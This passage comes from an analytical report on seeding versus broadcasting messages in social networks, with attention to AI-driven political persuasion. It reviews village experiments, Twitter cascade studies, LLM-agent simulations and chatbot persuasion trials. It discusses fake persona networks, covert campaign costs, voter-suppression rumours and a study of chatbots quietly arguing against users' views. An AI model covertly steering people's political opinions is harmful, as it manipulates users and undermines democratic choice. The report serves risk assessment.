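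The draft also tests the idea on networks from real villages. In a model of how news of microfinance spread in Indian villages, 11 random seeds did nearly as well as 10 central ones. Among Chinese rice farmers, six random seeds did nearly as well as five central ones, even with only two rounds of conversation.

The comparison depends on the message, as an invented network of 10,000 people illustrates. Ties are random, people have three contacts on average, and a "leader" has six. Each adopter gets one chance to persuade each contact. Seeds always adopt, while a broadcast directly persuades 1 percent of the population. The table gives the average number of adopters.

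| Chance of persuading each contact | One random seed | One leader | Three random seeds | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 | about 200 |
| 2 in 3 | about 6,350 | about 7,900 | about 7,900 | about 8,000 |

When the message spreads well, three random seeds match one leader, and how the campaign starts hardly matters. When it spreads poorly, one leader has the same effect as 1.5 random seeds, and neither produces many adopters. The broadcast does best in both cases, but it needs thousands of times as many contacts, and its advantage over a few seeds is tiny when the message spreads well. Cascades can therefore be a strong reason to seed a few people without being a reason to choose leaders.

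Extremely well-connected people matter more when a message spreads poorly. A person with 120 contacts, added to the first row's network, would produce about 41 adopters, the same number as 20 random seeds would. That is still only 0.4 percent of the population, and most of the benefit comes from the person's large direct audience.

In all of these models, seeding one more person never makes a cascade smaller, whether or not that person is a leader. So if a broadcast to everybody affects each person as much as seeding would, it can't do worse than seeding, as in the DeGroot model.

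The cost of finding central people is another argument against seeding them. The draft cites an estimate that surveying the social networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months. Online, anyone can see follower counts at almost no cost, but these don't show who persuades whom. If AI makes each additional contact cheap, a campaign could add random seeds instead of identifying the most persuasive people.

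If a campaign has little time before an election or another deadline, a randomly seeded message may not reach well-connected people soon enough, so the campaign may need proportionally more random seeds. Akbarpour and colleagues also warn that random seeding does poorly if people adopt an idea only after enough of their contacts have, and a few extra seeds don't fix this.

### When one friend is not enough

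People may need only one friend to tell them about a job or a rumour, but they may need to hear from several before they join a risky protest or give up a political belief. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy named spread that requires several contacts "complex contagion", as distinct from "simple contagion", which requires only one. The seeds that work best for complex contagion differ from those that work best for simple contagion.

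Suppose 10,000 people stand in a circle, each connected to the two nearest people on each side, and each person adopts an idea once two of their contacts have. If two seeds stand side by side, the people next to them are connected to both and adopt. The next people along then adopt, and so on until everyone has. If the seeds stand on opposite sides of the circle, nobody else adopts, because nobody is connected to both.

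If people adopt a message only after several of their contacts have, a hub (a person with very many contacts) can't convince 500 followers alone, because each of them gains only one adopting contact. Ten such hubs in different parts of the network may reach 5,000 people and convince none. Ten close friends can be more effective because they can convince the people who know several of them.

A 2009 study by Watts and Dodds tested clustered seeds by simulating 10,000 people in groups of ten. Each person adopted once 15 percent of their contacts had, so only people with six or fewer contacts would respond to a single adopter. Watts and Dodds compared one random seed, ten scattered random seeds and one close-knit group of ten. The close-knit group could start large cascades under a wider range of conditions, including some in which the average number of contacts was ten times the six-contact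 limit for responding to a single adopter. In random networks without groups, the arrangement of the seeds made no difference to when large cascades were possible.

They suggest that targeting close-knit groups may work better than targeting influential individuals. But the scattered seeds were random people, so the experiment doesn't directly compare groups with hubs. It also doesn't show how a campaign would win over ten friends at once, which could be harder than persuading ten strangers.

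Complex contagion fits the Decatur opinion leader better than the celebrity. A neighbour whose friends all know each other can persuade one of them, who then becomes a second source of the message for the rest, whereas a celebrity's followers may not know each other.

A threshold rule also makes homophily a bigger obstacle. Suppose people adopt an idea once 15 percent of their contacts have, and 90 percent of their contacts are in their own group. Even if everyone in group A adopts, only 10 percent of the average group B member's contacts have adopted, so the idea stops at the boundary between the groups. In the DeGroot model, it would cross slowly. Seeding or broadcasting to both groups avoids the problem if enough people in each adopt.

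If a broadcast counted as much as a friend, someone who needs to hear a message from two sources before adopting it would need only one friend to adopt it, and the contagion would become simple. People may not give a political advertisement that much weight. But a network of fake personas might pass for several independent people, which is one reason to ask whether the same message is more persuasive when it comes from several accounts.

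### Networks of AI agents

Researchers have begun to study such questions with simulated people powered by language models. These agents read posts and write replies, so both the content of a message and the number of contacts who repeat it can persuade them.

*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) compares ways of choosing manipulators in simulated networks. The researchers placed agents on networks from Twitter and Reddit, gave them opinions from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), and used mainly GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. At each step, one agent wrote a post and its followers reported their new opinions. The researchers turned two, four or six agents into manipulators, who took the most extreme form of the view they already held and posted more often. They ran each simulation ten times.

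They chose the manipulators in four ways:

- at random
- by number of followers
- by betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others
- by community, spreading the manipulators across large, moderate communities on both sides of the issue

The community method consistently produced more polarization than the other methods, including choosing the most-followed agents. Adding more manipulators made polarization faster and stronger. Manipulators who never changed their position had much larger effects than persuadable ones, whose networks often drifted back towards where they would have been without manipulation. Countermeasures such as adding neutral posts or filtering extreme ones helped but generally didn't undo the polarization.

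This seems to support spreading seeds across groups over seeding hubs, but polarization here means the variance of opinions, which can rise without the average moving. If half the agents start at −0.2 and half at 0.2, and manipulators push them to −0.5 and 0.5, the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.25 while the average stays at zero. The community method is suited to raising variance because it deliberately recruits on both sides. Someone campaigning for one candidate would want to move the average instead. Seeding the most-followed agents might do that better, but the experiment doesn't test it.

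Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, measured movement towards one side. In each trial, 12 agents discussed a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content, over six rounds. After the first round, each agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary posts per round. The hostile posts came either from a single account or from four accounts that took turns, and in both cases the agents together saw 60 hostile posts per trial. Real campaigns with more accounts usually reach more people, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of accounts from the effect of reach.

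The full experiment had 448 trials across seven small open-weight models and four topics, including two conditions without hostile accounts. On a scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further than one account in the main set of models (95 percent interval −0.009 to 0.125). In three larger models, the difference was −0.040 points (−0.113 to 0.035). Both intervals include zero, so neither difference is reliable.

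If agents needed to hear from several separate sources, as in complex contagion, four accounts should have had an advantage. But each agent saw only one hostile post at a time and may have paid little attention to who wrote it. The four accounts also phrased the argument independently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of accounts. It doesn't test the effect of opinion leaders either, because no hostile account was more central than another.

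### Can AI agents stand in for people?

Agents reproduce some effects of network structure. In the groups Yazici and colleagues studied, the time taken to halve disagreement closely matched the theory, and better-connected groups agreed sooner. But the DeGroot model failed to predict the groups' final opinions. A simulation could therefore predict how fast a group will agree and still be wrong about what it will agree on, which is what matters to a campaign.

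Agents also hold on to their starting opinions much less than people do. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. They fitted DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models to the results, with and without homophily and with and without a pull towards an opinion built into the language model. Adding this pull improved the fit most, reducing the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 percent, while homophily and stubbornness (attachment to starting opinions) barely helped.

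In the fitted equations, the weight on an agent's starting opinion never exceeded 4 percent, even though the instructions kept reminding agents of it. The weight on the model's own opinion was between 17 and 37 percent. These weights imply that starting opinions determine at most about 12 percent of a group's final average. A broadcast that moved every agent's starting opinion by 5 points would therefore move the final average by at most about 0.6 points, and seeding a few agents would usually move it less. By contrast, many human participants in the laboratory games of Agranov and colleagues never gave up their first guess. Some of the pull toward the model's own opinion may come from the instructions or from how the researchers measured opinions. Probine and colleagues caution against using agents in place of people without separate validation.

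It is also unclear whether agents average opinions at all. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, gave an agent a "yes" or "no" answer to defend, told it how many of its ten peers disagreed, and asked again. The chance that it would switch stayed low at first, rose steeply around a certain level of disagreement and then levelled off. This looks more like a threshold response than averaging, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert note that classic experiments on human conformity found a similar curve.

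The share of peers that had to disagree before an agent changed its position depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents generally switched only when more than 70 percent of their peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini agents needed about 40 to 50 percent. If half of an agent's contacts had adopted an idea, a GPT-4o-mini agent would generally adopt it too but a Gemini agent would not, so the same seeds could start a large cascade with one model and none with the other.

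The direction of the change also mattered. When the questions asked about feelings towards a policy, Gemini switched from "yes" to "no" at 63 percent disagreement, but from "no" to "yes" only at 93 percent. The researchers then put 100 agents in ten different networks, with 80 percent giving one answer to such a question. A "no" majority won over the entire "yes" minority in every run, but a "yes" majority of the same size never won over the entire "no" minority in three of the networks, including the one that connected every agent to every other. A researcher who tested only one of these majorities could conclude that network structure hardly matters or that it decides the outcome, depending on which majority they tested.

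All these studies used small or older models, and newer ones may imitate people better. For now, simulated agents are useful for finding effects to test on people, but not for estimating how much opinion leaders increase a message's reach. The simulations give more direct evidence about networks where many accounts are AI agents. In those networks, the underlying model's biases could matter more than the choice of seeds.

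## What happened when messages were seeded in real networks?

On real platforms, most messages spread little or not at all. In *Everyone's an Influencer*, Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011) tracked links on Twitter for two months in late 2009. In their data, 1.6 million users made 74 million posts containing a link that hadn't come from anyone the poster followed. The researchers traced reposts of each link through the poster's followers, those people's followers, and so on. The team included Duncan Watts, whose earlier simulations with Dodds had cast doubt on the importance of influentials.

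The average cascade had 1.14 members, counting the person who started it, or about one repost for every seven original posts. Most links got no reposts, while a few got thousands. The longest cascades ran to nine steps, but most of those that spread at all stopped after one.

The team then tried to use data from the first month to predict who would start large cascades in the second. The only useful predictors were how many followers a user had and how often those followers had reposted them before. The model predicted about 8.7 reposts per link for users who ranked highest on both. This was very accurate as an average for the group, but the model explained only 34 percent of the variation between individual users (R² = 0.34). Most large cascades came from people with many followers and past successes, but most people with those advantages didn't start large cascades.

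Bakshy and colleagues paid people to rate about 800 of the linked pages. The more interesting pages spread further on average, but adding the ratings didn't improve predictions of how far links would spread. If AI writes more interesting messages, they may spread a little further on average, but a campaign still couldn't tell in advance which ones would spread widely. The researchers recommend spreading the risk over many accounts.

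The study's influence estimates could be too high because of homophily, or too low because many people read a link without reposting it. The team also says that getting someone to repost a link doesn't mean changing their political opinion. The data predate Twitter's use of an algorithm to rank posts, so a small account's post may spread differently now.

### The price of a repost

Bakshy and colleagues also asked which users a marketer should pay. They assumed that recruiting person i costs

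c_i = c_a + c_f × f_i,

where c_a is a fixed cost of finding and signing up each recruit, f_i is the recruit's number of followers, and c_f is a price per follower. They set c_f at one cent, based on news reports about paid tweets, and tried different values of c_a.

With no fixed cost for finding recruits, the least influential users were the best value. They had about 14 followers each, would charge 14 cents, and gave over fifteen times as much influence per dollar as the most influential group. Even at a fixed cost of $100 per recruit, users of roughly average influence were the best value. Top accounts became the best value only when the fixed cost reached about $1,000.

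An invented example shows why the answer changes. An ordinary account with 1,000 followers gets one repost per link, while a large account with a million followers gets ten.

| Fixed cost per recruit | Reposts per $1,000, ordinary accounts | Reposts per $1,000, large accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| $100 | 9.1 | 0.99 |
| $1,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| $5,000 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Large accounts are expensive because they charge for a huge audience that rarely reposts. But a campaign pays the fixed cost only once to get ten reposts from a large account, compared with ten times to get them from ordinary accounts. With these numbers, large accounts are the better choice when the fixed cost is above $1,100.

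AI agents could plausibly lower the fixed cost by finding suitable accounts, writing to them and negotiating. In the example, cutting that cost from $5,000 to $100 turns a threefold advantage for large accounts into a ninefold advantage for ordinary ones. Cheaper recruitment should therefore push a campaign away from prominent accounts and towards large numbers of ordinary people, which begins to resemble a broadcast. The risk of exposure is the main thing that could prevent this shift, and AI does not reduce that risk.

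If AI could deliver the message directly to the same people for less than a cent each, and they gave it as much attention, a campaign paying an account a cent per follower would be paying only for the followers' trust and for reposts. It would be paying mostly for trust, since each link averaged 0.14 reposts.

Bakshy and colleagues calculated all this from observational data on users who chose their own links. They warn that material supplied by an outsider may spread quite differently, and they offer the result as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

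### Broadcasts inside viral hits

A post with 10,000 reposts may have spread through long chains of friends, or one celebrity may have posted it to an enormous audience. Structural virality, a measure that Sharad Goel and colleagues developed, distinguishes these cases by averaging the number of steps between every two people in the cascade. If 100 people repost directly from one account, nearly every pair is two steps apart, and the average is 1.98. If the same 101 people form a single chain, the average is 34.

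Goel and colleagues measured structural virality across billions of events on Twitter. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes their surprise that "even the very largest events are, on average, dominated by broadcasts". According to *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on simulating recommender systems, they found a correlation of only 0 to 0.2 between a cascade's size and its structural virality. A post's reach is therefore a very poor guide to whether it spread through a long chain of shares.

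The pattern also appears on the Chinese platform Weibo, not just Twitter. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) reports a structural virality below 2 for about 97 percent of the Weibo cascades with fewer than ten reposts. That figure is less striking than it looks, because small cascades have little room for long chains, but the paper also shows single news stories with around 600 participants that spread almost purely by broadcast. Fake news had somewhat higher structural virality than true news.

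Political material may be a partial exception. Chan, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Message or the Messenger*, note that Goel's team found online petitions spreading more from person to person than other content did. Chan and Lai's team couldn't see who had passed a petition to whom, so they used the timing of signatures on the Obama White House's petition site to infer that successful petitions were also more viral in structure than unsuccessful ones. *Innovation adoption* (2021) cites Liang's findings that broadcasting dominated the spread of a major health event on Twitter, but that messages that spread from person to person were more likely to cross ideological lines. If the second finding holds generally, person-to-person spread is more useful to a campaign that wants to reach the other side than to one that only wants a large audience.

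Most large cascades are therefore poor evidence for the two-step flow, because they are what Watts and Dodds would call media influence. But repost data don't record when someone reads a post and brings it up at dinner. To find out what conversation adds, researchers have to ask people or measure what they do, and they have to choose the seeds at random to avoid mistaking homophily for influence.

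### Who makes a good seed?

Most experiments that seed messages in real networks took place in villages, where researchers can reach everyone. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) reports two from India. In the first, researchers told three or five households in each of 213 villages in Karnataka about a free raffle. Anyone who rang a certain number would win some cash or a mobile phone, and more callers didn't reduce anyone's chances. The researchers picked the households at random in a third of the villages, chose respected elders in another third, and chose "gossips" in the rest. The gossips were people other villagers had named when asked whom to talk to in order to spread news of an event.

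Villages averaged 8.1 calls when the seeds were chosen at random, 6.9 when they were elders, and 11.7 when they were gossips. The difference between gossips and random seeds isn't statistically significant (p = 0.19); chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The result is unclear partly because some of the randomly chosen households happened to include a gossip. Villages where at least one gossip heard the news made about 65 percent more calls than villages where none did (p = 0.04).

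The second experiment tested the same idea on childhood vaccination. In 521 villages in Haryana, where few children were fully vaccinated, the team recruited six people per village as ambassadors for monthly immunisation camps and reminded them by text and phone for a year. When the ambassadors were chosen at random, an average of 18.1 children came to each camp. When they were gossips, 4.9 more came, an increase of 27 percent (p = 0.05), though the paper's abstract gives 22 percent.

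In other villages, the team asked residents whom they trusted for advice, or who was both trusted and good at spreading news. These ambassadors brought in 1.8 and 2.4 more children, respectively, than random ones. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish them from either the random seeds or the gossips, but they give no sign that choosing people for their trustworthiness helped. The gossips stood out for being sociable: 46 percent said they interacted with others very often, compared with 37 percent of the trusted people and 26 percent of the random ones. This fits Decatur, where sociable women were much more likely to be leaders and status mattered less, and it gives campaigns some reason not to choose seeds by rank.

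A cheaper way to find sociable people is to pick residents at random, ask each to name a friend, and seed the friend. Popular people are named more often, so the friends are better connected on average than the people who name them. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, tested this method in 176 villages in Honduras with 24,702 participants. Health workers visited selected households monthly for 22 months to talk about pregnancy and infant care. The share of households visited ranged from none to all across villages, and the researchers selected households either at random or through friends. Two years after the start, they measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice in all participants, including those in households that were not visited.

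Choosing friends was discernibly more efficient for 34 of the 117 outcomes. For these, the programme could get the same result by visiting 7.4 percentage points fewer households. To spread the belief that fathers should attend prenatal care, for example, it needed 32 percent of households instead of 39 percent. When the researchers allowed for visits that never took place, choosing friends did better on 93 outcomes, but the average reduction fell to 2.9 points. For some outcomes, the programme's effects also spread a second step, to friends of friends.

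Seeding the best-connected people has worked less reliably. In an earlier Honduran trial (Kim et al., 2015), researchers handed out tickets for chlorine and multivitamins in 32 villages. In some villages, the seeds were the 5 percent of people named by the most others, but they did no better overall than random seeds. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, reanalyzed the data to find out why. In villages where ties concentrated more heavily on a few people, seeding those people led to less use of chlorine. There was no such pattern for multivitamins.

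Hsiao and Christakis explain this result as complex contagion. Because fewer people took up chlorine, they treat it as the behaviour that needs more reinforcement from friends, which followers connected mainly to a hub can't give each other. In their simulation of 100 people who adopt once 15 percent of their contacts have, seeding the ten best-connected people converts everyone in a random network but only slightly more than half in a network dominated by hubs. The field evidence is thin because only nine villages were hub-seeded for each product, and low uptake may have causes other than a high threshold. Still, it agrees with simulations by Watts and Dodds in which very prominent people often started smaller cascades.

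Results from other trials of popular opinion leaders are also mixed. Hsiao and Christakis list an anti-smoking programme among the successes and a large HIV-prevention trial among the failures. *Algorithms for seeding social networks* (Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues, 2023) reports that network-based targeting substantially raised the adoption of health practices in a trial in urban India, partly among people the programme hadn't targeted.

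These results give a rough estimate of how much more a chosen seed achieves than a random one, which the models had to assume. In the raffle, nominated seeds produced about 1.4 times as many calls as random ones, and nobody would have called without any seeds. In the Honduran example, the drop from 39 to 32 percent makes a friend worth about 1.2 random households. In the town with ten leaders, one leader was worth eight random contacts, or about five if everyone kept their original views. Real nominated villagers seem to have a much smaller advantage, at least for simple news and health advice. The Haryana figures don't allow the same calculation because the study compared gossips with random ambassadors, not with villages that had no ambassadors. If random ambassadors achieved almost nothing, the gossips' advantage per person would be very large.

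Adding more random people may not be a full substitute either. Villages with five raffle seeds didn't produce significantly more calls than those with three.

### Seeds against a broadcast

In one village in the Karnataka experiment, a seed unexpectedly broadcast the news by making posters about the raffle. The village produced 106 calls, compared with an average of about nine. The researchers left it out of their main analysis because the news hadn't spread by word of mouth. Though only one village, it shows how quickly a public announcement can outpace word of mouth when the message is simple and obviously useful.

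In some Haryana villages, the programme also sent text reminders to a third or two-thirds of the households that had already brought a child to a camp, on average 34 or 68 families. These texts had no significant effect on attendance, and their estimated effects were much smaller than that of choosing six gossips. Banerjee and colleagues see this as evidence against Akbarpour and colleagues' argument that a few more random seeds can replace well-chosen ones.

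The comparison is not quite fair, though. The ambassadors had agreed in person to spread the word and received phone calls, while the parents got automated texts about something they had already done once. In the models' terms, ε may have been close to zero, in which case even messaging everybody would achieve almost nothing. A conversation with a chatbot might do much more than a text message, but estimates of its direct effect have to come from experiments on AI persuasion.

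*When Less Is More* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of seeding against broadcasting. In November 2016, the Indian government withdrew its 500- and 1,000-rupee notes overnight and then changed the rules more than fifty times in seven weeks. The researchers distributed pamphlets explaining the rules in 225 villages in Odisha, either to every household in a hamlet or to only five, whom neighbours had nominated as good at spreading and explaining information. They also varied whether everyone or no one in a village learned which households had the pamphlet.

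Three days later, interviewers asked people how many others they had discussed the rules with and tested what they knew. They also offered each person a choice between an old 500-rupee note and a promise of 200 rupees, in cash or lentils, a few days later. People could still deposit the old note at a bank, so anyone who understood the rules had good reason to choose the note. The figures in the table are the estimated effects added to the average for the villages with five unannounced seeds.

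| | Five households, unannounced | Five households, announced | Every household, unannounced | Every household, announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People talked to in three days | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge score out of 100 | 57 | 60 | 59 | 57 |
| Chose the 500-rupee note | 5.9% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% |

Broadcasting beat seeding on all three measures when nobody knew who had the pamphlet, but seeding did better when everybody knew. In the latter case, only the difference in conversations was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.03, against 0.06 for knowledge and 0.10 for the choice of note). Giving the pamphlet to five households and announcing who they were worked about as well as delivering it privately to about ten times as many.

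Banerjee, Breza and colleagues think the reason is embarrassment. Asking a neighbour about the pamphlet is normal when only five households got it, but when everyone knows that every household got it, asking means admitting that you didn't understand it. In a separate survey of 102 villagers, 85 percent said they had avoided asking acquaintances about the new rules because they feared being judged. If embarrassment is the reason, announcing the broadcast should reduce conversation more when the pamphlet is short, because it is more embarrassing to be confused by two facts than by twenty-four. It did, though the difference between the two lengths is not quite significant (p = 0.07).

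None of the opinion models can produce this result, because they hold the amount of conversation fixed. In Odisha, the delivery method changed how much people talked, so in principle a broadcast can do worse than seeding even if every pamphlet is just as informative.

Whether this favours seeding for AI persuasion depends on secrecy. A covert campaign can't announce whom it has recruited. Quietly giving a message to a few local people corresponds to the first column, which had the lowest scores for knowledge and for the choice of note. Private AI messages to everybody look more like the third column, one of the two best. An influencer's public post is closer to the fourth column, in which people talked least, because followers know that the others have seen it too and may be embarrassed to ask about it. But people can question a chatbot without a neighbour finding out, so a chatbot might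 remove the need for those conversations.

In 22 villages of the Honduran study, health workers visited every household, which is similar to a broadcast. Airoldi and Christakis report that for 113 of the 117 outcomes, visiting only a fraction of households nearly matched visiting all of them. This is weaker evidence for seeding than it seems. The visits had no detectable direct effect on 84 of the outcomes, and if visits don't change an outcome, visiting a third of households will work as well as visiting all of them. For the remaining outcomes, the researchers looked for the point at which they could no longer detect a difference from visiting every household. Most groups had only eleven villages, and failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there was none. The researchers documented effects on unvisited households for only 18 outcomes.

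### Celebrities who tweet about vaccination

In *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter*, Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023) tested celebrity seeds, which an online campaign might prefer. They worked with 46 celebrities and organisations in Indonesia on a campaign promoting vaccination. The campaign reached over 7.8 million Twitter users, according to J-PAL's *Celebrity Twitter endorsement for an immunization public health campaign in Indonesia*. The researchers randomised who tweeted when, and whether a celebrity wrote a message or passed on someone else's, so they could compare how users responded to similar messages with and without a celebrity's name attached.

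Users were 72 percent more likely to like or pass on a message if they could see that a celebrity was behind it. About two-thirds of this increase came from the celebrity being the author, and the rest from the celebrity passing the message on. If the pattern carries over to AI-written posts, a campaign would gain much more by getting a celebrity to publish a post as their own than by getting them to share it, though this would require far more of the celebrity. Messages that cited medical sources got 27 percent fewer retweets, even though citing sources might make a message more convincing.

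The team also surveyed 2,441 people by phone, according to J-PAL. People randomly exposed to more of the campaign's messages held fewer false beliefs about vaccination and reported more vaccination among their friends. In an earlier version of the paper, *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), the researchers called this part of the evidence "suggestive". Such evidence is still rare and valuable, because most studies of celebrities online measure only likes and shares.

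The experiment measures the value of a famous name but provides little evidence about word of mouth, because the celebrities were broadcasting to millions of followers. The study didn't compare the celebrities with local people, or with another way of sending the message to the same users at the same cost.

### From vaccination to politics

Nearly all of these experiments spread knowledge or encouraged healthy behaviour. Only five of the 117 outcomes measured in Honduras were attitudes. In an earlier version of the gossip paper, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014) say they designed the raffle so that villagers only had to hear about it and didn't need to trust the person who told them. By contrast, someone who hears an argument about abortion or immigration usually has an opinion already, and has probably heard the opposite argument from someone else.

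The difference matters because the second step seems to be weakest where the first step is weakest. In Honduras, knowledge spread more easily than practices. Seeding through friends also had a larger advantage for outcomes that were easier to change, although the correlation was modest (0.20 across all outcomes). If contested opinions are harder to change than knowledge of breastfeeding, seeding them through well-connected people would probably gain less. This agrees with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which stubborn followers weaken seeding more than any other factor.

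Some political messages are much more like news of a raffle than like an argument. A false report that a polling station has closed only has to be heard and believed once, and few people have a prior opinion about it. The same is true of rumours about an unfamiliar candidate. The village results are a fairly good guide for such messages, which sociable local people could spread widely.

Seeding also depends on whether the chosen people cooperate. More than three-quarters of the people the Haryana team approached agreed to become ambassadors, and gossips had the lowest refusal rate, at 16.5 percent. The ambassadors were promoting free vaccinations for a programme run with the state government. A campaigner asking people to repeat a partisan message would surely be refused more often.

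I expect the finding about embarrassment to transfer better than the rest, since people also avoid political conversations in which they might look ignorant. Testing that would take an experiment with a political message, randomly assigned seeds and a measure of opinion among people who never saw the message themselves. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) describes a country-scale experiment that randomly exposed people to one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a mobile data coupon. The same design, with opinions in place of coupons, could show whether a second friend has more effect than the first.

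Seeding is also difficult to scale. Banerjee and colleagues caution that villagers can name good spreaders in a community of about a thousand people, but perhaps not in one of a million. A campaign could treat a country as a collection of thousand-person communities, but at five seeds per community, a country of 50 million would need 250,000 seeds. Any human organisation would struggle to recruit that many people in secret. AI agents might manage the conversations, but a campaign that can talk to 250,000 seeds can probably talk to a large share of their neighbours as well.

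## How much does AI persuade the people it reaches directly?

Whether a campaign gains more by talking to opinion leaders or to their neighbours depends partly on ε, which is how far a message moves an ordinary person it reaches directly. Researchers have measured ε for AI in experiments with well over 100,000 people. The leader effect, δ, remains unmeasured because they didn't single out opinion leaders.

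### What one conversation does

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Their final agreement was 9.4 points higher than in a control group, and 15.2 points higher among those who had disagreed at the start. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

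These figures are points on an agreement scale, not percentages of people. A 9.4-point shift could mean that everyone agreed slightly more, or that one person in ten moved almost the full length of the scale.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues ran before three national elections. Among more than 2,300 Americans in 2024, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a chatbot that supported her, and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional ads tested during the two previous elections. In the experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved more, by about 10 points.

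Newer models persuade more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders on ten British policy issues. The AI moved people by 13 to 14 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, moved people by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. The last figure shows roughly how far an ordinary person passing on an argument can move a stranger in a written chat, though a friend may be more persuasive.

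The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers forced it to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. If volume is what persuades, a follower who retells the argument will pass on only a fraction of its persuasive effect. The evidence is mixed, though. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that telling models to argue with facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect.

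Chen, Kalla and Le also compared chatbots with campaign videos, using seven models and 19,145 participants. They measured the share of people who supported each policy. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge residents, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved 13.6 percent of people and a video moved an estimated 5.9 percent.

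AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot versions that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. If sharing a message works the same way, a campaign that wants its audience to spread the word may gain more from existing supporters than from converts, but the experiments didn't measure sharing with friends.

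### Conversation or plain text?

A campaign could also publish AI-written text. In the 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with one model and 52 percent more with another, which implies that the message produced a shift of about 7 points. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a larger shift, 9.7 points, for written policy messages.

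A text that takes about a minute to read shifts opinion about two-thirds as much as a conversation does. If 1.5 times as many people will read a short post as will hold a conversation, the post has about the same total effect. Outside a paid survey, the ratio of willing readers to willing conversation partners is probably much higher than that.

### How much of the effect lasts?

Several teams contacted their participants again. Vargiu and Nai (2025) give the figure for Lin's team in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) followed up an earlier experiment on immigration.

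| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin's team, reported by Vargiu and Nai | 1 month | about a third |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the last row, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

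The effect may have faded because people forgot the arguments or, as the Friedkin–Johnsen model suggests, because their friends changed their minds back. A survey participant is usually the only person in her circle who had the conversation. With a stubbornness of 0.3, she would drift back until only about 30 percent of the shift remained, even if she forgot nothing. A broadcast that also moved her friends would not cause this drift. If forgetting explains the whole loss, the lasting ε is about 2 points, but if friends explain it, a broadcast to everyone could have a lasting effect of about 6 points. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, though the difference hardly matters for a conversation held the day before an election.

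### From paid participants to the public

The researchers paid people to take part in these experiments, but a member of the public can simply close the chat window. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 registered voters used a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

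The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of hints moved it by 0.034. The conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, and the hints shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Two things explain this tenfold difference. First, only about half of the stealth group met an argument for the assigned side because of the treatment. Second, those people moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives

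0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035,

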